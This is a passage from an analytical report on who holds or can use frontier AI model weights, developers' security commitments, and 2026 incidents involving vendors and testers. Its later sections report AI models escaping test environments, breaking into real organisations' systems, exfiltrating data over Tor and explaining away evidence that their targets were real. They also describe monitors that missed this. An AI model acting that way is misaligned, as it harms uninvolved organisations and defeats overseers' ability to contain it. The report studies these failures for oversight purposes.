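The article's author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as well. These centres are more independent because they take no money from developers, but involving them would give more outsiders access to unreleased models.

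Making a model "available" to the government could mean giving officials an account on the developer's servers or delivering a copy of the weights. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the government has not published its framework for carrying out the order. Conner also found it unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does prevent sharing, AISI could lose the early access it now gets from American companies.

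The secrecy of the tests might affect where the weights go, because officials cannot type classified questions into an ordinary commercial service. They need the model on a network approved for secrets, and someone has to put a copy there. AWS already hosts Claude on such a network, so the NSA could test a model without holding its weights. The government can also take a copy itself, as it did at Los Alamos. Nothing public establishes which route the NSA uses.

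Anthropic and OpenAI have given trusted partners privileged access to their models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies use its Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in their software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These partners use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic has not described giving any of them the weights. OpenAI's similar programme was called Daybreak.

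Developers originally chose these partners themselves. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding who could join. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). If the sources are right, a developer might have to answer for a partner it did not choose. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was also working with AI companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

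### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, unlike the British and American institutes, can require a developer to cooperate. It has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents. If these do not show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

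Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to three per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article does not mention weights, which are different from source code, the instructions people write to train or run a model. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may still be broad enough to cover weights. A developer would probably argue that the Commission can examine the weights on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. The Act gives that argument some support, because it requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to protect trade secrets. For now, the Commission clearly has a right to demand access to a running model, but its right to a copy of the weights is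 doubtful.

The table sets out the main arrangements.

| Party | Form of access | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, for models on Bedrock | Weight custody | A separate account for each developer, which AWS's Bedrock team operates | AWS; AWS Community |
| SpaceX and other companies that rent machines to Anthropic | Weight custody, inferred | Contract terms on security and independent audits for vendors that host Anthropic's infrastructure | Cape Fear Advisors; Morningstar; Anthropic |
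| Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | Weight custody for models sold on Azure, plus rights to OpenAI's models through 2032; custody of unreleased models unknown | Full contract not public | Joint statement of October 2025; Microsoft's Azure documentation |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Weight custody of o3 | Classified network with no internet connection; terms for the weights not public | Vox; Los Alamos National Laboratory |
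| Sandia National Laboratories, for its staff chatbot | Ordinary use; Microsoft presumably holds the weights | Separate instance on Azure | Sandia National Laboratories |
| Customers with air-gapped Gemini | Weight custody, possibly without the ability to read the weights | No outside connection; encryption inside the chips where the customer uses it | Google's and Nvidia's announcements |
| AISI and CAISI | Privileged model access | For Anthropic's models, an API and, where eligible, no retention of test content | Anthropic |
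| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Privileged model access for up to 30 days; weight custody unknown | Framework not public | Federation of American Scientists; Conner |
| Partners in Glasswing and Daybreak | Privileged model access | Selection by the developer and, reportedly, the government | Anthropic; Constantin |
| European Commission | Power to demand access to a model; right to a copy of the weights doubtful | Duties to limit requests and protect trade secrets | EU AI Act |

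## What do developers promise about partners who hold their weights, and can outsiders check?

Cloud companies hold model weights under mostly secret contracts, so the public has to rely on what developers promise in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on severe risks. Anthropic's promises are worth reading closely because a critic has publicly accused the company of breaking them, and two of its staff have replied.

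### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for some models. These were mainly models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To meet the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

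Anthropic promised to resist activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques rather than attacks aimed at Anthropic. It excluded states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

Anthropic's policy required the company to document how a model running in a partner's environment would still meet the ASL-3 criteria, even though the partner's safeguards might differ. The policy contained this clause twice, once for theft of the weights and once for misuse of the model. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of such documents, but not the full documents.

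In the summary it published later that month, Anthropic covered partners' security in a single table entry, which requires them to have "equivalent security controls" of nine kinds. It did not explain how it checks for these controls or what it does if a partner lacks them. Anthropic did list attacks on cloud providers among the ways a thief might reach the weights.

A footnote to the words "internal employees" limited Anthropic's promise to "basic" insiders, excluding "sophisticated" ones and any working under a state's control. A basic insider, however skilled, has no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to them or can request it for a limited time, so the term includes a technician who only maintains those servers.

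The previous version, six weeks old, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. It made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it worried about involved many people using an unguarded model. Anthropic argued that they were more likely to get one by finding a trick that defeats the public version's safeguards than through theft, and that only a few employees were capable of theft. But a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. The argument also assumes that few people have the access needed to steal the weights, which is less certain if cloud companies' staff count as insiders.

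### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was violating its policy. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft process Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
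3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order such a team to take the weights, and could help it by having staff alter access logs or reroute a new server's traffic.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running server could copy the weights from it.

For the last step, Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected chip. The paper sets out what a data centre would need to protect weights from someone with physical access, and most data centres did not yet have it. Habryka had no direct evidence of how the three companies guard the machines that run Claude. He inferred where the weights were from where each company sold the model. This evidence is imperfect because a company can sell access to a model that runs elsewhere, as Microsoft did when it added Claude to Copilot.

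Habryka also argued that neither exclusion applied. A cloud company's own team would already control the building, so it would not need a new kind of attack. He took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

He did not expect such a theft. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high, because the executives would risk prison and do their company permanent damage. Hodak's point suggests the danger is small, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because Anthropic had defined that promise by types of attacker, whether or not they had a good reason to attack.

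Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that the cloud companies could not extract the weights even if their executives wanted them to. Clinton answered that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with this concern. His two answers are compatible, but the second greatly weakens the assurance the first seemed to give, because Anthropic may require the same controls everywhere without claiming that they would stop the people who run the machines.

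Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario. He thought it natural to call anyone with authorised access an insider, citing guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For models at this level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

The two men also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, though he and others who had read the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no total, but he believed most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and he doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

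They were counting different groups. Anthropic's footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can log in to the right server or maintain it. Karnofsky had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He wrote that he had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

Both readings pose a problem for Anthropic. If access to the systems is what counts, its promise may exclude thousands of people, many of them at companies that compete with Anthropic. If only authorised access to the weights counts, the promise excludes far fewer people, and Habryka lowered his estimate to hundreds or perhaps tens. But most of a cloud company's staff and executives would then be outsiders, whom Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the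 weights, but he was not personally confident.

The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and in the changelog it justified the exclusion on the grounds that only a small number of "employees" could steal a model. But Karnofsky's broader meaning of "insider" is common in security work, and CISA's guidance counts contractors and vendors as insiders.

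No outsider had authority to decide the question. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided what an unintentionally ambiguous passage meant. Anthropic would then aim to clarify the passage in its next update. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision. The discussion ended without agreement on whether Anthropic had broken its policy.

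### What happened to the disputed wording

The next update, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, no longer includes the clause on partners' environments or the definition of insiders. Anthropic said it had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risks.

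Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But the policy no longer contains a specific standard for partners that the officer could check a contract against.

The consequences of falling short have also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict a model's deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the ASL-3 standard. Under version 3.4, the company describes its safeguards in periodic Risk Reports and either keeps to the description or reports noteworthy departures from it. The change may produce more honest accounts, because admitting a weakness no longer obliges Anthropic to withdraw a product, but it also gives critics like Habryka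 less to hold the company to.

Anthropic sets a higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that even insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer would also need security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Companies under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This standard might one day answer Habryka's worry about rival cloud companies, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

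### What the Risk Reports reveal about weight security

Anthropic kept using the disputed definition outside the policy. In its first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, it again promised protection against corporate espionage and again excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. It did not say in these passages whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, so the ambiguity Karnofsky had hoped to see resolved remained.

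An appendix to the February report lists ten security controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and technical limits stop anyone from saving weights outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Most of the controls concern Anthropic's own staff and equipment, and Anthropic did not describe any that partners operate.

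One of the ten shows why this matters. Anthropic wrote that only approved devices under its own management can log in to systems containing model weights. But AWS's staff operate the account in which Claude runs on Bedrock. Either Anthropic was describing only its own systems, or AWS's staff never log in to the machines that hold the weights. Knowing which is true would do much to settle the dispute with Habryka.

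Anthropic cited public safety for blacking out part of the passage on second-person approval and all of another appendix, including its title. Public safety is a reasonable ground for withholding details that would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether the hidden text concerns partners.

The February report also disclosed that Anthropic does "not currently monitor usage" in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, which run Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that refuses fewer requests. In 2025 Anthropic had said it used offline monitoring, which checks stored conversations for misuse, in all environments. Every Claude Gov user has a security clearance, which makes misuse less likely, but Anthropic has to trust the government and Amazon to notice it.

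A second *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August and again covered weight security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes another list of ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that more than half of the controls have limitations, but not how serious those limitations are.

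According to ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, as were state attackers who use new combinations of unknown flaws. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers. It also expected its task to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose "security maturity" is uneven.

This remark about providers is Anthropic's frankest published statement on the subject. It fits poorly with the 2025 requirement that partners have equivalent controls, but it doesn't prove that any partner falls short. Two companies can require hardware keys and keep audit logs, yet differ in how well they do it. Anthropic may also keep its most capable models away from the weaker providers. It has not published a comparison of its hosts.

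Version 3.4 lets Anthropic redact the public version because of "contractual obligations with third parties", so a confidentiality clause in a cloud contract could keep a partner's weaknesses out of it. Anthropic promises to minimise redactions, to disclose that each one exists and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, which makes it harder for executives to hide a serious problem from staff.

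After several Anthropic models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company set stricter requirements for testing partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The requirements cover privileged access to models, not custody of their weights.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed the security controls it would need for a model with "High" capability, meaning it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The controls included restricted access, protection of the software supply chain and regular outside audits. OpenAI did not set separate conditions for Microsoft or any other company that hosts its models. It also did not distinguish, as Anthropic did, between insiders it would and would not guard against. This leaves less room for a dispute over definitions,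 but makes it harder for an outsider to show that OpenAI has broken a promise about its partners.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous ability, from level 2 for help with weapons of mass destruction to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND designed level 2 to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, and its scale includes insiders only from level 3. At level 2, it hardly matters whether a host's employee counts as an insider, because the level is not meant to stop someone with that much access.

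Google mainly uses its own data centres, so it has less need for a clause on outside hosts, but it did not explain how the recommended levels apply when Gemini runs on customers' premises. Its framework covers only Google's own models, not the Claude weights that Google holds for Anthropic.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This duty covers a cloud company's employees whether they count as insiders or outsiders.

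However, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and has no specific rule for hosts, so a developer could meet the duty with a general description. The law matters more once a developer makes a specific promise, because it forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic had made its 2025 promise in such a framework, a court might have had to decide who counted as an insider.

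The law does little to help outsiders discover a breach. Developers may redact their published frameworks to protect security or trade secrets, though they must keep the full text for five years. They have to report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a partner's employee who copied the files and did nothing visible with them. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

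Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the removal of the policy's partner clause does not mean that the company has no legal obligations regarding partners.

The EU comes closer to regulating hosts directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to adequately protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". This presumably includes rented data centres, since weights are no safer there than in a developer's own.

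The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The Code asks them to protect unreleased weights in several ways:

- Keep an internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored.
- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing while a model runs.
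- Restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices.

Signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same aims. Even so, the Code addresses the weakness Habryka described, a person with physical access to a running server, far more directly than Anthropic's own policy does. The register would also record who holds copies of which models, which outsiders cannot now find out.

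Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must give it an initial report of a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days. Unlike under SB 53, this applies even if no one has been hurt. But the register and the detailed reports are not public, so citizens and customers have to rely on the Commission to read them critically.

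### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's security, its models and one of its Risk Reports. The check by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most open because METR published its criticism in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. None of the checks in the table establishes that a partner protects Claude's weights as well as Anthropic does.

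| Outside check | What it examined | Does it cover partners' environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifications that Anthropic cites (SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001, CSA STAR Level 2) | Anthropic's security controls and its management of security and AI | Anthropic's 2025 document does not say |
| Audits of Anthropic's first ASL-3 design | The design of its controls | Anthropic's 2025 document does not say |
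| Tests by AISI, CAISI and METR | The models themselves | No |
| METR's review of the February Risk Report | The section on automated research | No |
| NCC Group's review of AWS's Nitro system | The design of AWS's servers | Yes, but not the handling of Claude's weights |

Each certification has a defined scope. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period. If the company relies on a cloud provider, the accountant may leave out the provider's controls and assume that they work. Customers then have to consult the provider's own report. This practice is normal and disclosed, but it resembles the way KPMG's audits of Symantec left out the partners' work. Even if Anthropic and its cloud provider are both certified, neither auditor may have examined how the provider handles weights.

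The audits of the ASL-3 design were more specific to weights. Anthropic reported that they led to important suggestions for improvement, but it did not name the auditors or describe the faults they found. An audit of a design also cannot show whether people follow it. Version 2.2 called for plans to test a sample of the controls in operation, but Anthropic has not published the results of any such test at a partner's site.

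The review of Nitro is most relevant to Habryka's argument. Nitro is the hardware and software that separates AWS's customers from one another and from AWS's own staff. AWS says it gives no employee, however senior, a way to read what a customer is processing. The security firm NCC Group, which AWS hired to review the design, found no gaps that would undermine this claim. One participant in the debate with Habryka cited the review as evidence that an executive could not simply walk up to a server and take the weights.

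Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of finding ways in. Another problem is that Nitro protects a customer's account from AWS, but on Bedrock the account that runs Claude belongs to AWS's own Bedrock team. AWS says it has built newer Bedrock software, Mantle, to keep its operators out as well, but NCC Group reviewed Nitro. The review makes casual theft by a data-centre technician look unlikely. It provides much less evidence about what the engineers who design and update Bedrock could do if their employer told them to.

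METR's review shows what a well-informed outsider can contribute. METR saw material that Anthropic had not published and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Nobody has published a similar review of the appendix on weight security.

Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of any part of a Risk Report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report. A review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers would then see almost everything Anthropic had removed from the public version, including the caveats on its security controls. But they would be reviewing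 Anthropic's account of its security, and the policy does not provide for inspections of a partner's data centre.

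## Have AI developers' partners already failed in similar ways?

No partner is publicly known to have lost the weights of a frontier model. The closest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second breach, criminals attacked a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. They gained access to billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". That description is too vague to tell whether they got any weights, and it doesn't suggest that a leading closed model was involved.

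The absence of a known theft is weak reassurance, because a developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. But partners have failed with privileged model access. In 2026 several developers disclosed that contractors had misused a model, or that a model had attacked real organisations while an outside firm was testing it.

### Contractors with a stolen key

Anthropic uses data-labelling vendors, outside companies that supply people to rate Claude's answers or hold conversations with it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few of these contractors were using models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model.

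One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise sharing with selected partners through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August Risk Report, reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They obtained no weights or customer data.

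*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) probably reported the same incident on 22 April, since the model, the month and the route through a vendor all match. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it had not discovered the misuse on its own, just as Symantec had not noticed CrossCert's test certificates until Ayer reported them.

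### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic found a much larger problem on the same platforms. In May 2025 it released its first model with filters designed to stop people getting help with biological weapons, but those filters did not run on any of the vendors' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges with Claude. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than just choose between prepared answers.

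The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so a check of that record would have found no dangerous requests, whatever the contractors had typed. Symantec's software at least logged the flags that CrossCert's managers overrode, although nobody at Symantec read the log.

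The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic now thinks many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It also acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to draw dangerous answers out of a model.

Anthropic still had the conversations themselves, so it could look back. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent during the eleven months:

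| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| From red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the reasoning, getting serious help with a weapon would take many sessions over several weeks, and most of these conversations were short.

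This review was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic itself said a red-teaming job would have been good cover for an attacker, yet its staff read only about 8 per cent of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming. If a real attacker had written four of them, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72 per cent of the time. A reviewer who did read one might not have recognised it, because asking dangerous questions is part of a red-teamer's job.

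Anthropic also corrected its first Risk Report, which had not considered the vendors' platforms. It had rated the relevant risk in February as very low and now thinks it was low. It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. It is unclear how Anthropic found the gap. The tip about the stolen key arrived in the same month and concerned the same platforms, so investigating the tip may have exposed the gap.

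Anthropic appears often in this history partly because it publishes more about its failures than its rivals do. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad but was surprised that the company disclosed them. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from any rival about its own safeguards.

### Break-ins during outside security tests

Developers also use outside firms to measure how well a new model can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model attacks a made-up company on a closed network and tries to find a hidden piece of data. The developer turns off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. Safety then depends heavily on the network really being closed.

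Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure in some tests that the security company Irregular built for several developers. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular's test machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. In a few runs, Claude went beyond the exercise and broke into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, it took login details and reached a live database.

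Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

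In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that the first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as severe.

Other developers had the same problem with the same partner. In early August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another organisation during a test by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident, and CyberScoop named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved.

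In September, Google confirmed a newspaper report that Gemini had broken into three companies' servers in May, again during testing by Irregular. The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). By then, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). TechSpot criticised Google for keeping quiet for months (*Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

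| Developer | Tester | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | Irregular | January 2026 | Anthropic found it after about seven months, while preparing for METR's review |
| Anthropic (first three) | Irregular | From April 2026 | Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, about three months after the earliest |
| Google | Irregular | May 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September |
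| Meta | Irregular | Before August 2026 | The Information reported it in August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI's security team found it on 28 July |

### Why nobody was watching

Anthropic already had the transcripts of its tests and found three incidents within two days of starting to look, so the evidence was not especially hard to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that a company-wide security drive begun in April had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

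According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor covered only 0.2 per cent of the kind of traffic in which the incidents occurred. If it had sampled whole runs at random, it would have had about a 1.4 per cent chance of including any of the seven incidents. A three per cent sample would probably have exposed CrossCert's 106 test certificates, but it would have had only a 19 per cent chance of including any of these incidents.

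Irregular explained its own failure in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August. The break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help because the models were supposed to be attacking something, so nearly everything they did looked suspicious. Irregular also had to complete a typical round of tests in two or three days.

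This is a real difficulty, but any test meant to be offline allowed a simpler check. Traffic from a closed network to the outside world is a warning sign whatever the model is doing, so nobody has to judge whether a particular attack belongs to the exercise. Anthropic's later experiments also suggest that such a check is useful. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst-behaved model's break-in because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

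Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real website, and its background check had not revealed the match. It presented the later disclosures by other developers as the same issue, arising from a single test scenario. One scenario cannot account for all the incidents, because Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google did not do so until September. Either Irregular did not yet know about Gemini's break-ins or it did not consider Google a relevant customer.

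In *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, published by the news site The Record, the security specialist Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey objected that Irregular had given no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered outsiders no way to verify its improvements. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought that a company selling such tests should have solved the monitoring problem first. The Record also noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were in total.

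It is unclear who had vetted Irregular's environments. Anthropic conceded that neither company knew the internet connection was open, and that it would have helped to check every route to the internet carefully before testing began. Each company seems to have relied on the other to get the setup right. Unlike Symantec's four partners, which all worked for one CA, Irregular worked for several competing developers, so its mistakes affected at least four of them.

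### The government tester's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers one exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that they would resemble the conditions a human attacker works in. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though in several cases only a person's alertness prevented it.

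On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour. The activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. Anthropic took months to find the incidents at Irregular, but AISI still considered its own detection too slow. Its general security monitoring had detected the activity, and AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

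In this case only the tester held the records. ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when it published its Risk Report in mid-August. Anthropic has good reasons for agreeing not to keep the content of some government tests, but it may then have to rely on the government to notice when something goes wrong. AISI has since started to require a justification for internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

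### What Anthropic asked of its testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it announced that they had resumed under a set of practices. It had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- **Isolation.** The test environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's API. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
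- **Trial runs.** Under close human supervision, the model first tries to break out of the environment. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look beyond the permitted targets.
- **Clear limits.** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than a statement that there is no access, which may turn out to be false.
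- **Live monitoring.** Software follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the software alerts a person and ends the run.

Some evaluations may still need internet access. For those, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far.

The first practice would probably have been enough at Irregular, since Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. The others matter in case isolation fails again. In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

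The practices leave much of the checking to the testers. Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, but it did not describe inspections or penalties for a tester that breaks its commitment. Symantec also gave its partners detailed procedures and then relied on others to find out whether the partners followed them. Anthropic is in a better position to check for itself, because it has transcripts of many outside tests and has said it will monitor more of them.

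The practices also cover only some of the partners with privileged access. They exclude data-labelling vendors, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

### Questions from Congress

In a letter on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about how it contains its models, whether it can detect unusual activity in real time and how it decided to reduce safeguards for tests. Three days later, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of the House wrote to ask Anthropic whether it had verified its partner's environment, why Irregular had detected nothing, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's monitoring (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They also asked Anthropic to publish the logs.

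Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter on 2 September, because Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He asked again whether anyone at either company had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He also saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

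Anthropic had admitted two days earlier that it overlooked outside evaluations, which largely supports that last criticism. Its refusal to publish everything is easier to defend, since the transcripts could identify the organisations its models had attacked. It did release the transcript of one incident in September. Casar had also complained that Anthropic would not confirm that there had been only three incidents, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week after his letter.

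Anthropic has given METR much of the access that it denied to Congress. Under an agreement announced with the fourth incident, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

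## Where does the comparison between certificates and weights hold, and where does it fail?

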